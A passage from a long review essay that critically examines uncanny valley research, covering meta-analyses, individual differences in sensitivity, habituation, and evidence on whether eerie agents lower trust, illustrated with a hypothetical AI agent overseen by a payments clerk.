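None of 48 correlations between participants' attitudes towards robots and their reactions was significant either. With 72 people, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.23 to reach significance, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. The participants were also mostly white, well-educated Americans, with an average age of 20.

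### What the large pooled effect measures

The largest summary of this research seems at first to settle the question. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, pooled 247 effects from 72 studies. They arrived at a large effect, with a Hedges' g of 1.01 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. The effect varied with the way researchers had made or chosen their figures:

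| Technique | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distorting a face | 1.46 | 0.69 to 2.24 |
| Choosing existing robots, characters and people | 1.20 | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| Rendering a figure more or less realistically | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.36 |
| Morphing one image into another | 0.94 | 0.64 to 1.24 |

But g compares only two averages, and a curve needs at least three points. In the invented ratings of Maya, if the standard deviation is 1.5, the gap between the almost photographic face and the real person gives a g of about 1.33 in both columns. The gap between the almost photographic face and the stylised character gives 0.67 in the valley column and −0.33 in the slope column, where people prefer the almost photographic face. Averaging the two gaps gives 1.0 for the valley and 0.5 for the slope. A researcher could therefore get a moderate pooled "uncanny valley effect" from data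 that contain no valley.

Diel and colleagues calculated separate effects for the two sides of the valley where the studies allowed it. Almost human figures were rated much worse than humans (g = 1.34), but this would also happen if ratings rose steadily with human likeness. They were also rated worse than more artificial figures (g = 0.64, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.86). This second difference is the evidence for a dip, and it is clearly above zero.

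The dip was smallest when researchers asked about positive reactions such as liking. Diel and colleagues think such questions measure uncanniness poorly. An eerie android may still look more alive and familiar than a newly designed machine, and a viewer can feel warmly towards a film character whose animation is unsettling. They recommend asking directly about eeriness or creepiness. This is sensible, but it changes the hypothesis somewhat, because Mori's vertical axis represented affinity, and a rise in eeriness need not mean an equal fall in affinity.

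The choice of "almost human" figures also matters. Critics have objected to distorting faces, for example by moving the eyes apart, because this makes a face look wrong but it is debatable whether it makes the face less human. Diel and colleagues defend the method because distorted faces do produce the specific feeling of eeriness, and they suggest that departures from a norm may explain more than human likeness does. Their animal data support this suggestion, since four studies with animal pictures yielded a g of 1.94 even though making an animal more realistic does not make it more human.

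Existing robots and characters are more like what people meet in daily life, but their pictures also differ in lighting, pose and expression. Only three studies had standardised such pictures. Their pooled g was 0.82, with an interval from −0.12 to 1.77. The estimate is still large, but three studies are too few to tell whether the effect remains when pictures are standardised.

In this meta-analysis, neither mismatched features on one face nor a face paired with a mismatched voice produced a significant effect. This seems to contradict Kätsyri and colleagues, who counted four out of four experiments as supporting mismatch, but the two reviews drew on different experiments. Diel and colleagues left out two of those four, one because its pictures contained visual noise and the other because its researchers had not set out to reproduce Mori's curve. The evidence for mismatch as a cause is therefore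 good, but less uniform than the earlier count implies.

### Missing studies

Journals tend to publish positive results more readily than null ones, which can inflate a pooled effect. Diel and colleagues found that less precise experiments reported larger effects, a common sign of this publication bias. When they removed the 66 least precise effects, the pattern was no longer significant, though only just (p = .051), and the pooled effect fell to g = 0.68.

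Diel and colleagues also examined the distribution of the p-values. If researchers had tried one analysis after another until they got a significant result, many p-values should lie just under 0.05. Instead, 207 of the 213 significant results were at or below 0.025. They concluded that the effect is real and that neither publication bias nor selective analysis can account for it.

That conclusion seems right, but the distribution of the significant results doesn't show how many null results are missing, and some certainly are. Diel and colleagues dropped 26 of 98 otherwise eligible studies because the articles did not give enough information to calculate an effect, which they say happened mainly with nonsignificant results. So the true average is probably below 1.01. If the correction for imprecise experiments reduced the effect in the comparison with artificial figures by the same proportion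 as the overall effect, g for that comparison would be about 0.46.

The average effect may not mean much here, because only about 1% of the variation among the effects came from sampling error. Nearly all the rest reflects differences between the experiments, such as the figures, the questions and the participants. The average doesn't predict how people would react to any particular face, including Maya's.

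### Reaction times, gaze and other indirect measures

Participants can guess what a questionnaire about creepy robots is for, so some researchers measure behaviour instead. They time how long people take to classify a figure as human or artificial, or record where people look and for how long. Such measures also work with infants and monkeys. Researchers have reported valley-like reactions in both, although the infant studies relied on gaze and used very few figures.

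Diel and colleagues identified 14 indirect measures. They found large effects on how often people disliked a figure and how long they took to categorise it, as well as effects on avoidance and viewing time. They found no significant effect on other behaviour, including how much money people sent to a figure in a trust game and how often they judged a statement to be a lie. These two measures are the closest to an overseer's decisions, but few studies have used them. Of the 14 measures, 12 appeared in fewer than five studies.

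Indirect measures often don't show clearly how people feel. A slow response shows that a face is hard to categorize, but not that it is unpleasant. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025), a review of research on animated characters that talk with users, similarly notes that people in eye-tracking studies may stare at a face because it is striking or takes effort to process. It also reports that no physiological or neural signal has been consistent across studies. Diel and colleagues advise against relying on indirect measures alone. They add that in experiments that measured both ratings and performance, ratings usually showed the effect when performance did not.

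So the evidence for the valley still consists mainly of what people say they feel. That is reasonable evidence for a hypothesis about feelings, but it gives less reason to expect that an eerie Maya would change which payments the clerk approves.

### Real robots and the missing part of the curve

Another way to avoid odd pictures is to consider only robots that somebody has built. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) pooled 49 studies with 3,556 participants, who had met the robots or seen them in photographs or videos. It excluded morphs, drawings and virtual characters. All the studies used the Godspeed scales, a standard questionnaire that includes ratings of how humanlike and how likeable a robot is.

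Mara and colleagues found that liking rose with human likeness and then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale, with no dip. But they had hardly any data where Mori predicted a dip, because almost no robot averaged more than 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness. A third of the evaluations were of a single model, NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a robot. The team concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject Mori's central claim.

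Human likeness accounted for only about 5% of the differences in liking between samples, even in the part of the curve that could be drawn. Part of the remaining variation is noise, because the typical sample had 21 participants. Still, how humanlike a robot looks seems to have only a minor influence on how much people like it.

The two meta-analyses have nearly opposite weaknesses. Diel and colleagues included figures from the critical region of the curve, but many of these were artificial blends or distortions. Mara and colleagues had realistic material but few robots from that region, and they used ratings of liking, which may miss eeriness. Neither result refutes the other. A good test would need many lifelike robots or characters designed to look good, and direct ratings of eeriness.

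Mori's claim that movement deepens the valley has less support. Mara and colleagues found that moving robots seemed more humanlike than still ones but no more or less likeable, and that movement did not change the shape of the curve. They had only 19 results for still robots, so a small effect remains possible. The two studies of movement that Kätsyri and colleagues accepted found that people liked movement steadily more as it became more natural.

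### Why some experiments find a slope

Some researchers have tested nearly human figures and found no valley. Diel and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Kätsyri, Beatrice de Gelder and Tapio Takala in which affinity increased with human likeness, a pattern called an "uncanny slope". Marcus Cheetham and colleagues blended computer-modelled faces with human ones and found that familiarity rose from the model through the ambiguous blends to the human, which they called a "happy valley". Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found no difference between people's responses to an android and to a human. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* also cites experiments in which ambiguous blends near the human end made a good impression.

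Diel and colleagues noticed that morphing experiments that found no valley tended to start from a face that already had human proportions, such as a computer model of the same person, whereas those that found one tended to blend a human with a robot, an animal or a cartoon. They suggest that blending similar faces covers too little of the scale of human likeness. A realistic computer model may already be past the valley, or its proportions may be too normal for anything to look wrong. They therefore advise researchers not to blend similar faces.

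Kätsyri and colleagues adopted the opposite advice, to blend only faces of similar shape, because blending dissimilar ones leaves ghosting and blur. Blending a robot with a person covers a wide range of likeness, but it is also the pairing most likely to produce an ugly picture in the middle. When such a series yields a valley, it is hard to know whether people disliked the half-human face or the bad blend. Diel and colleagues raise a version of this doubt themselves, because toymakers and engineers design dolls and robots to look attractive, but nobody has designed the blends between them and a human.

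Morphing alone is thus unlikely to settle the question. Researchers could instead hold the amount of processing constant and vary whether the features match. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman did this, but the effects they found were small.

### Avatars and talking characters

The newer reviews concern figures more like Maya. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, pooled 13 studies of virtual avatars with 2,343 participants. They classed the avatars as cartoonish, moderately realistic or highly realistic and ran a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. For example, if one study compares cartoonish avatars with moderately realistic ones and another compares moderately realistic avatars with highly realistic ones, the method can use both to estimate how cartoonish avatars compare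 with highly realistic ones.

Highly realistic avatars were rated more attractive than moderately realistic and cartoonish ones, and more trustworthy than cartoonish ones. According to the paper's summary, moderately realistic avatars were the eeriest, which would be an uncanny valley. The evidence for this is weak, because only five studies measured eeriness and none of the differences between the three levels was significant. The p-value for the difference between moderately realistic and cartoonish avatars was 0.433.

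The claim comes from a ranking score that expresses how likely each level of realism is to rank above the others. For eeriness, moderate realism scored 74.5%, high realism 44.7% and low realism 30.9%. Such a score produces an order even when the differences could easily be due to chance. Mori would have predicted this order, but Tao and colleagues' data are also compatible with no difference between the levels.

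The review of talking characters covers 29 studies in which people talked or played a game with a character instead of looking at pictures of one. It marked the uncanny valley effect as present in 8 studies and unclear in 21. The unclear results are weak evidence against the hypothesis because many of the studies never tested it. According to the review's table, 14 of the 29 did not measure uncanniness. The review also excluded machinelike characters, and without that end of the scale a study can compare one humanlike character with another but can't trace a fall from the first peak.

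*The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* also rated the quality of 17 studies as weak, 12 as moderate and none as strong. No study followed people over time, and the average interaction lasted 11 minutes, whereas a clerk might work with Maya for months.

Some individual findings are still informative. In one experiment, people found a character that spoke of its own feelings, such as hunger, more uncanny than one that recognised the user's feelings, which fits the idea that machines are unnerving when they seem to feel. In another, a highly realistic version of a celebrity seemed less uncanny than a cartoonish one, the opposite of what we would expect if greater realism made characters uncanny. Viewers who know the celebrity's face may notice more quickly that a cartoon has got it wrong.

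These reviews include little evidence on faces and video from generative AI. Diel and colleagues searched the literature in March 2021, and Mara and colleagues included studies only up to December 2020. Much of the older research used robots or computer-modelled characters with visible flaws. If viewers can't distinguish a generated face from a photograph, it belongs on the second peak of Mori's curve, next to a real person, and should cause no unease. A generated video with a good face but badly timed lips could still cause unease.

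### The version that fits the evidence

Little evidence now supports the general form of the hypothesis, that any figure will become repellent as it gets close enough to human. Liking usually rises with human likeness, the dip in liking appears in different places or not at all, and the androids in Strait and colleagues' photographs were less eerie than cruder robots with one very human part.

The evidence better supports a conditional version of the uncanny valley, in which realism makes people less forgiving of flaws but doesn't cause unease by itself. On this account, people find a figure eerie when it is realistic enough for them to judge it by human standards and some part of it fails to meet those standards. Diel and colleagues describe two experiments that support this account. In one, people became more sensitive to a face's proportions as the face looked more human. In the other,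 exaggerated expressions seemed stranger on more realistically rendered faces.

If this is right, there is no fixed degree of human likeness that designers must avoid. Ratings of a series of faces would form a valley if the nearly human faces had flaws, as they often did in early computer animation, and a slope otherwise. This would explain much of the disagreement between experiments. It also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, because a researcher can nearly always find some flaw in a face that people have already called eerie. To avoid the circularity that Lay and colleagues warned about, researchers have to name the flaw before they collect the ratings. For Maya, they might predict that delaying her lip movements by a set fraction of a second will make her eerier, and that the same delay will matter less on a cartoon.

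## Differences between people and changes with exposure

One clerk may find a talking face creepy while another sees nothing odd about it. A firm that gives its clerks Maya might want to know which of them will find her unsettling, and whether they still will after a month.

Researchers usually approach the first question with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. If anxiety and eeriness ratings correlate at .30, anxiety accounts for 9% of the variation in people's eeriness ratings.

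### Nine traits and three androids

*Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley* (MacDorman and Entezari, 2015) examined how nine traits relate to people's reactions to androids. The 489 participants who finished the study were students at a public university in the American Midwest, with an average age of 23.5. They filled in a questionnaire for each trait and then rated six figures in short video clips: a robot vacuum cleaner, a mechanical humanoid, a man giving an interview and three androids. MacDorman and Entezari counted students as sensitive to the uncanny valley if they rated the androids as eerier and less warm than other students did.

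| Trait | Typical of a high scorer | r with eeriness | r with warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude to emotional contact with robots | Would not feel relaxed talking with robots | .41 | −.38 |
| Sensitivity to reminders of our animal nature | Would hate to touch a dead body | .34 | −.21 |
| Belief that humans differ from robots | Thinks the difference is fundamental | .28 | −.37 |
| Anxiety | Gets stressed easily | .18 | −.13 |
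| Neuroticism | Is tense and emotional | .16 | −.12 |
| Concern over mistakes | Gets upset at making a mistake | .13 | .01 |
| Personal distress | Goes to pieces in an emergency | .12 | −.07 |
| Religious fundamentalism | Believes in one true religion | .12 | −.24 |
| Belief that androids differ from other robots | Would relate to androids differently | −.03 | .26 |

The strongest correlation was between students saying that they wouldn't feel relaxed talking with robots and rating a talking android as eerie. It is also the least surprising, because the two questions are nearly the same. General personality traits predicted eeriness much less well. Anxiety accounted for about 3% of the variation in eeriness, and concern over mistakes for less than 2%.

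Sensitivity to animal reminders looks more informative, because its questionnaire has no items about robots. But it does include items on glass eyes and a human hand in a jar, and two of the three androids had an open skull with wires showing, while the third protests in her clip when somebody hurts her arm. The correlation of .34 may therefore partly reflect disgust at damaged bodies and could be weaker for an intact face like Maya's.

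Gender was more strongly related to eeriness ratings than most of the traits were. On a scale from −3 to 3, women gave the androids an average eeriness rating of 0.88 and men 0.37, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Women also scored higher on every trait except the belief that androids differ from other robots. The correlations in the table do not adjust for gender, so some of them may partly reflect these gender differences.

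MacDorman and Entezari also fitted a statistical model of how the traits might work together. In this model, religious fundamentalism raises sensitivity through attitudes to robots, while sensitivity to animal reminders raises eeriness directly. The model is compatible with the data, but it can't establish what causes what because the researchers did not vary any of the traits.

### Unease about androids or about everything

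Suppose two clerks both rate Maya's eeriness at 5 out of 7. The first also rates a cartoon and a real person at 5, while the second rates both at 1. Only the second clerk shows an uncanny valley, but a measure based on Maya alone would give both clerks the same sensitivity score.

In *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity*, a reply to MacDorman and Entezari, Burleigh (2015) raised a related objection. He argued that researchers should examine each person's pattern of responses, because analyses of whole groups can hide very different patterns. *Stimulus-category competition, inhibition, and affective devaluation*, which did examine individuals, reports that most participants showed a valley-like pattern but some did not.

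MacDorman and Entezari partly addressed this problem. None of the nine traits correlated significantly with how eerie the students found the human, so anxious students were not simply calling everything eerie. But the researchers did not calculate how far each student's ratings dropped between the androids and the other figures, which would have measured an uncanny valley more directly.

### Attitudes, novelty and human uniqueness

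Attitudes to robots were also linked to eeriness ratings in *Walking in the uncanny valley* (Destephe, Brandao and colleagues, 2015), which showed 69 French and Japanese people videos of a humanoid robot walking in a happy, sad or neutral way. People with a negative attitude to robots rated its eeriness at 2.99 out of 5 on average, against 2.79 among people with a positive attitude, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The robot had a plain head without facial features, so the result may owe more to a general dislike of robots than to a near-human appearance.

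Sasaki, Ihaya and Yamada (2017), in *Avoidance of Novelty Contributes to the Uncanny Valley*, tested whether people who avoid new and possibly threatening things find hard-to-classify faces eerier. They measured this tendency with a seven-item questionnaire in two large Japanese samples online. In the first experiment, 722 people rated blends of a cartoon face and a human face. The blends came from Yamada's earlier experiment, with a black mask added over the hair and the outline of the face because another study had criticised the pictures for visual noise. Avoidance correlated at .11 with the eeriness of the hard-to-classify blends and did not correlate significantly with the eeriness of the others.

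In the second experiment, 511 people rated blends of a doll and a human. The correlation between avoidance and eeriness was .09 for hard-to-classify faces, which was only just significant, and .04 for easy ones. These values are too close together to show that avoidance matters only when a face is hard to classify. More than half of the 1,200 people recruited did not finish the experiment, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who finished. Even if both results are accurate, avoidance accounts for only about 1% of the variation in eeriness.

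The evidence is similarly uncertain on whether the valley is deeper for people who react badly to a lack of structure. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley* reports two experiments on this question, with 226 and 336 people. The valley was deeper for such people in the second experiment, which used many small steps of human likeness, but not in the first, which used three levels.

Some people believe that humans have an essence no machine could share, which psychologists call essentialism. In an experiment from Ratajczyk's doctoral dissertation, *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (2025), 94 people, mostly Polish students, met four characters in a virtual café. Those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the eeriest character, a moderately humanlike robot, eerier than others did (r = .30). The correlations for the other three characters (.12, −.16 and .01) were not significant.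 With 94 people, a correlation of .30 is compatible with a true value from about .10 to .47. MacDorman and Entezari found a similar correlation, .28, in a sample five times as large, which makes a link of roughly this size more believable.

In the dissertation, Ratajczyk also analysed 224,544 YouTube comments on videos of 33 real robots. Commenters used more negative language, and more words such as "creepy", about the more humanlike robots. A valley-shaped pattern appeared only when Ratajczyk ranked the robots by their facial features. The comments are evidence of how people talk about robots outside the laboratory, but Ratajczyk did not measure the commenters' beliefs or personalities, so the analysis can't show who reacts most strongly.

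### Age

Most participants in the studies above were young. In *The Uncanny Valley Revisited*, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, Tu (2019) predicted a weaker valley in older people because MacDorman and Entezari had found that anxiety and sensitivity to animal reminders decline with age.

The published version of this research, *Age-Related Differences in the Uncanny Valley Effect* (2020), covered 255 people: 77 aged 18 to 39, 87 aged 40 to 59 and 91 aged 60 to 87. They saw pictures from a set of 83 robots, gave their impressions and said whether they would want each robot as a companion or for practical help. The two younger groups showed an uncanny valley, but the oldest group did not and preferred humanlike robots for both purposes. According to Tu, participants were more willing to accept robots they considered trustworthy.

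The two traits are unlikely to explain such a large change. Among the students in MacDorman and Entezari's study, age correlated with sensitivity to animal reminders at −.13, and this sensitivity correlated with eeriness at .34. Multiplying the two gives an expected correlation of about −.04 between age and eeriness by this route. The link with age might be stronger in a sample that included pensioners, but other explanations are possible. Older people may notice small flaws in a picture less readily, or people born in the 1940s may always have seen robots differently. A study that compares age groups at a single time can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

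Other research also points to a weaker, though not always absent, uncanny response in older people. *Genders of Participants and Robots Modulate Uncanny Valley Effect in Older Adults* (Huang, Nakashima and colleagues, 2023) found a weak uncanny valley in older Japanese adults. Older men liked blended female faces more than younger men did, and the researchers suggest that gender differences may explain some of the weakening. In Germany, a team at the University of Jena showed robot videos to 60 people, half aged about 70 and half about 20. *Older adults are more open to robots than previously believed* (Electronics360, 2020) reports that the older group was less anxious and hostile towards humanlike robots than the team had expected.

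Tu cites a study in which infants showed no uncanny valley until they were about a year old. If that is right, people learn at least part of the response, perhaps as they gain experience with faces.

### Culture, autism and expertise

Destephe and colleagues expected Japanese participants to find the walking robot less eerie than French participants would, because Japanese religious tradition distinguishes less sharply between natural and artificial things. They found no such difference. The French participants felt warmer towards robots in general, contrary to the stereotype that Japanese people love robots. But there were only 22 Japanese participants, who were also younger on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in eeriness. It can't show whether culture affects how people respond to more lifelike faces, or whether people in different countries place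 different amounts of trust in humanlike chatbots.

The gender difference has appeared in more than one country. MacDorman and Entezari note that women also rated androids eerier than men did in an earlier Indonesian study.

Evidence on autism is very limited. Ueyama used a model to simulate how autistic children might respond to robots, rather than observing their responses. Destephe and colleagues gave their participants a ten-item autism questionnaire but left the results out of their paper.

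Knowing about the uncanny valley doesn't seem to change how people react. In Ratajczyk's café experiment, 22 people who knew the concept and 64 who did not gave similar eeriness ratings. Destephe and colleagues found that previous exposure to robots was related to how attractive people found the study's robot, but not to how eerie they found it. Neither result is about expertise with AI, since someone who builds language models may know a lot about how an agent fails but have no particular experience with androids.

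### Whether the unease fades

Psychologists have two reasons to expect that people will get used to an eerie agent. One is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like a neutral thing more after seeing it repeatedly. The other is affective habituation, in which strong feelings about a thing weaken with repeated exposure.

*Persistence of the uncanny valley* reports a test of this with real robots. Each of 58 Japanese students met either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a man, or Robovie R2, a machinelike robot with a head and hands. To make the android uncanny, the researchers gave it a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements. The students had a short chat with the robot, then two mock job interviews in which it acted as a friendly or an unfriendly interviewer. They rated the robot after each meeting, and the session took about an hour.

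Average eeriness fell from 3.25 out of 5 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third, a difference that was not quite significant (p = .08). The fall was about the same for both robots, so the android remained eerier. The students also took a timed word-sorting test, an indirect measure of how strongly they associated the robot with eeriness. Its results showed no reliable change.

The robot's behavior made more difference than how often the students met it. The unfriendly robots had an average eeriness rating of 3.30 and the friendly ones 3.03, a gap nearly as large as the one between the android (3.31) and the machinelike robot (3.01). Robovie scored 4.15 for liking when it was friendly and 3.26 when it was unfriendly, but the android's manner had no significant effect on how much the students liked it. A friendly manner may therefore do little to make people like an agent whose appearance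 has already put them off, although the evidence is limited to one android in one experiment.

The small fall in eeriness may not be due to the meetings. Every student met a robot three times, so no comparison group rated the robot repeatedly without talking to it, and people sometimes give milder answers when they see the same questions again. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* also cites interviews with festival visitors who had met an android, most of whom did not mention any uncanny feeling. That fits the idea that unease fades during a conversation, but these visitors may not have been uneasy in the first place.

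If unease fades over weeks of work, any effect it has on the clerk's decisions may fade too. A clerk who is strict with Maya's payments in the first week could become more lenient by the tenth, even if the agent is no more reliable.

### Passing moods and unreliable measures

Traits stay fairly stable over months or years, but a person's reaction to a face also depends on their mood, how tired they are and what the face has just done. Sasaki and colleagues measured both mood and personality in their second experiment. People in a worse mood found the faces slightly eerier, both for faces that were hard to classify (r = .12) and for those that were easy (r = .14). These correlations are at least as large as the one for novelty avoidance.

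To show that sensitivity to the uncanny is a trait, researchers would have to test the same people weeks apart, preferably with different faces, and check whether the same people reacted most strongly each time. MacDorman and Entezari, Sasaki and colleagues, and Ratajczyk each collected only one set of eeriness ratings per person. The android experiment collected several from each student, but its published results compare group averages, so they do not show whether students kept the same rank from one set to the next.

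Noise in the measures also makes correlations look smaller than they are. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The standard formula is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Researchers often estimate a questionnaire's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how closely the answers to its items agree. In MacDorman and Entezari's data, alpha was .87 for anxiety and .78 for eeriness. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two from .18 to about .22. The same correction raises the correlation for sensitivity to animal reminders from .34 to .42, and that for concern over mistakes from .13 to .16. Better questionnaires would therefore make the weak correlations only slightly stronger.

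The problem is worse in small experiments. In the android study, alpha for eeriness was as low as .62. If a personality questionnaire were equally unreliable, a true correlation of .30 would appear as about .19. With 58 people, an observed correlation must reach about .26 to be significant, so researchers would probably miss the true one.

Burleigh's argument seems to require measuring the depth of each person's valley, but this also has a drawback. The depth is the difference between two ratings, so it contains the noise of both. Sasaki and colleagues found that the eeriness of hard and easy faces correlated at .50 in one experiment and .63 in the other. If each rating had a reliability of .80, the difference between them would have a reliability of only .60 in the first experiment and .46 in the second.

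The true link between a lasting trait and a lasting sensitivity could be larger or smaller than the figures corrected for noise. A bad mood affects all the answers in a session in the same way, so alpha includes it as real variation. Some people also choose extreme answers on every questionnaire, which can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated measures.

### Choosing overseers by sensitivity

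These correlations are too weak for a firm to do well by choosing overseers who are sensitive to the uncanny, or by adapting Maya to each clerk's personality. Suppose a firm picks only clerks who score above the median for anxiety. With a correlation of .18 and bell-shaped scores, about 56% of them would also be above the median in how eerie they find androids, against 50% if the firm picked at random. Using attitudes to robots instead (r = .41) would raise this to about 63%. Selecting for sensitivity would also tend to favour women over men and religious fundamentalists over other people, which the firm might have trouble defending.

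The firm can adapt the interface to a clerk without using a personality test. It can ask the clerk to rate how unsettling Maya is, and ask again a few weeks later.

Selecting sensitive people would make sense only if they were better at finding errors, and none of these studies tested that. MacDorman and Entezari suggest that perfectionists may detect more defects in an android, but they did not test detection. Even if they are right, that would not show that perfectionists are better at finding errors such as duplicate invoices.

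The closest evidence comes from the second experiment by Sasaki and colleagues, in which participants sorted the blended faces into dolls and humans as quickly as they could. People who avoided novelty were no faster, but they were slightly more likely to call an ambiguous face human (r = .12). This reflects a lower threshold for calling a face human rather than a better ability to tell the two apart. The task could not measure accuracy for these faces, because a face that is half doll and half human has no correct category.

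Research on trust has not shown whether sensitive clerks are better overseers. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley and found that most used still pictures or imagined situations and relied on subjective measures of trust. To answer the question, researchers would have to give sensitive clerks and other clerks real outputs with known errors and compare their d′.

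## Whether an eerie appearance lowers trust

A clerk can find Maya creepy and still trust the agent to read invoices correctly. To find out how often eeriness lowers trust, Alipour and colleagues searched seven databases in October 2024 for studies that measured both an uncanny response and some form of trust. They found 53, of which 41 tested whether the two were connected. Seventeen reported a direct effect, in which people trusted an eerie agent less. Twenty-four reported a conditional or indirect effect, which depended on something like the agent's job or worked through another variable. Ten found no effect. The counts add up to more than 41 because ten studies reported both a direct effect and a conditional or indirect one.

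The results differ according to what the researchers asked:

| What the study measured | Studies that tested the link | Direct effect | Conditional or indirect effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or trustworthiness | 17 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| A related judgement, such as competence or credibility | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| An intention, such as following advice or buying something | 17 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

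Direct effects appeared in 11 of the 17 studies that measured trust itself and in 6 of the 24 that measured related judgements or intentions. The studies also differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that an eerie face affects what people say about trust more than what they plan to do.

The reviewers accepted each research team's interpretation of its results. If a team said it had found an uncanny valley, they counted one, even though 23 of the 53 studies used a single figure or a narrow range of figures. They also counted an effect as conditional if a team suggested that some factor mattered without testing it. Some of the evidence for the 17 direct effects is therefore weak, and the 24 conditional effects don't reliably identify the conditions under which eeriness matters.

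### Eighty robot faces and a trust game

Alipour and colleagues suggest that the strongest evidence for a direct effect comes from a 2016 paper by Mathur and Reichling. According to Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, the pair searched Google Images for phrases such as "robot face" and took the first 80 clear pictures that met their criteria. Each robot had to be a real machine designed to interact with people, and it could not be a toy or a copy of somebody famous. These rules kept them from simply picking faces they already found creepy.

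One group of people rated how mechanical or human each face looked. A separate group of 342 rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with each robot. Liking rose at first as the faces became more human, then fell well below neutral and recovered somewhat for the most human faces. The curve was almost the same when the researchers used only faces that showed little emotion.

Other participants then played a trust game with the robots. The money was imaginary, but the researchers promised a real bonus to people who played well, according to Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over “Uncanny Valley”*. People sent less money as the robots became more humanlike, but the trend reversed near the human end, and the most humanlike robots received the most.

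This dip in trust was less robust than the dip in liking. According to Discover, it disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional faces. When they repeated the experiments with two series of digitally composed faces, liking dipped in both, but the amounts of money did not show the same valley as before. Alipour and colleagues instead report that the effect on trust did not depend on the robots' expressions and that the composed faces replicated it. Atlas of Science agrees with Discover about expressions, describing the effect on trust as weaker than the effect on liking and sensitive to the emotion on a robot's face. Some of the distrust may therefore have been a reaction to a robot's expression rather than to its being almost human. Mathur told Discover that trust depends more on context than liking does.

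The valley's position is also uncertain. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues found the dip in liking again in *Uncanny but not confusing*, a later study at several sites, but closer to the mechanical end of the scale than to the human end. A nearly photorealistic Maya might already be past the dip.

Oudah and colleagues found a dip in trust in another trust game, with 730 people. They used deep learning to create five series of bot pictures, each running from machinelike to humanlike, and had 200 people rate each series. For the game, they chose the series with the deepest dip in pleasantness, though at least one other series had no dip. On average, people sent more than half of their money to every bot except the uncanny one. This shows that people may trust a bot less if its picture is unpleasant, but it doesn't show how often humanlike pictures are unpleasant. The result also depends on a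 single picture, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have found it unattractive rather than uncanny.

In the experiment with written descriptions of a bot's abilities, which of two pictures people saw made no significant difference. Information about what an agent can do may matter more than how it looks. But the two pictures came from near the ends of the series, and the uncanny picture was around the middle, so the experiment did not test whether a description can make up for an eerie face.

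### The agent's role

The agent's job may change how much its face affects trust. *Users' Affective and Cognitive Responses to Humanoid Robots* (Jung, Cho and Kim, 2021) compared robot hotel receptionists with robot tutors. According to Alipour and colleagues, 505 people saw pictures of five robots that looked increasingly human and answered a single question about whether each would be trustworthy in its job. Trust dipped in both jobs, but less for tutors. Jung and colleagues had chosen tutoring as the job that needs more expertise, so people may have thought more about the robot's knowledge and less about its face.

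Other studies in the review also suggest that people mind eeriness less in an agent that seems competent. But Grazzini and colleagues found in 2023 that emphasising the competence of highly humanlike robots made disappointed expectations more damaging to customers' attitudes. A firm that introduces Maya as an expert may win the clerk's trust at first, but the clerk may be more disappointed if Maya then behaves clumsily.

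### Eeriness without distrust

Weisman and Peña (2021), in *Face the Uncanny*, showed people a talking head with the participant's own face. In Alipour and colleagues' summary, seeing this double did not directly lower trust. It made people more uneasy, and greater unease went with lower trust. Researchers call this mediation, and calculate it as follows:

total effect on trust = direct effect + (effect on eeriness × effect of eeriness on trust)

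Suppose the double raises eeriness by one point and each point of eeriness lowers trust by 0.3. The indirect effect is then −0.3. If people also trust their own face 0.3 points more because it is familiar, the total effect is zero, even though unease is reducing trust. The effect of eeriness on trust is the least secure part of this analysis, because the experimenter assigns the avatar but not the unease. People who already distrust AI may find the double eerier because of that distrust. Maya also doesn't have the clerk's face, so any effect specific to meeting one's double would not apply to her.

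Kim (2022) compared cartoonish and hyper-realistic avatars in an experiment with 119 people. The review reports that people found the realistic avatars more uncanny and "freaky" but rated both kinds about equally trustworthy. But elsewhere the review lists this experiment among those that failed to vary eeriness effectively. If that is right, the experiment can't show that eeriness doesn't lower trust. The sample was also small enough, at about 60 people per group, that an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.36 standard deviations in either direction.

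Mal and colleagues (2024) showed realistic and abstract virtual humans to 65 people on a flat screen and 26 in virtual reality. On the screen, people found the realistic figures eerier but trusted both kinds about equally. In virtual reality, people trusted the realistic figures more and did not find them significantly eerier. Mal and colleagues suggest that realism builds trust and that eeriness may have cancelled this benefit on the screen. But they did not test whether eeriness and trust were related, and 26 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference in eeriness. Alipour and colleagues therefore classed the study as inconclusive.

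### Realistic avatars that people trusted more

In some recent experiments, more realism led to more trust. Baake, Schmitt and Metag, in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness* (2025), expected people to trust stylised presenters more than realistic ones. Each of their 491 participants in Germany watched one of four one-minute AI-generated videos, in which a realistic or stylised man or woman explained research on gene therapy for colour blindness. All four videos used the same script.

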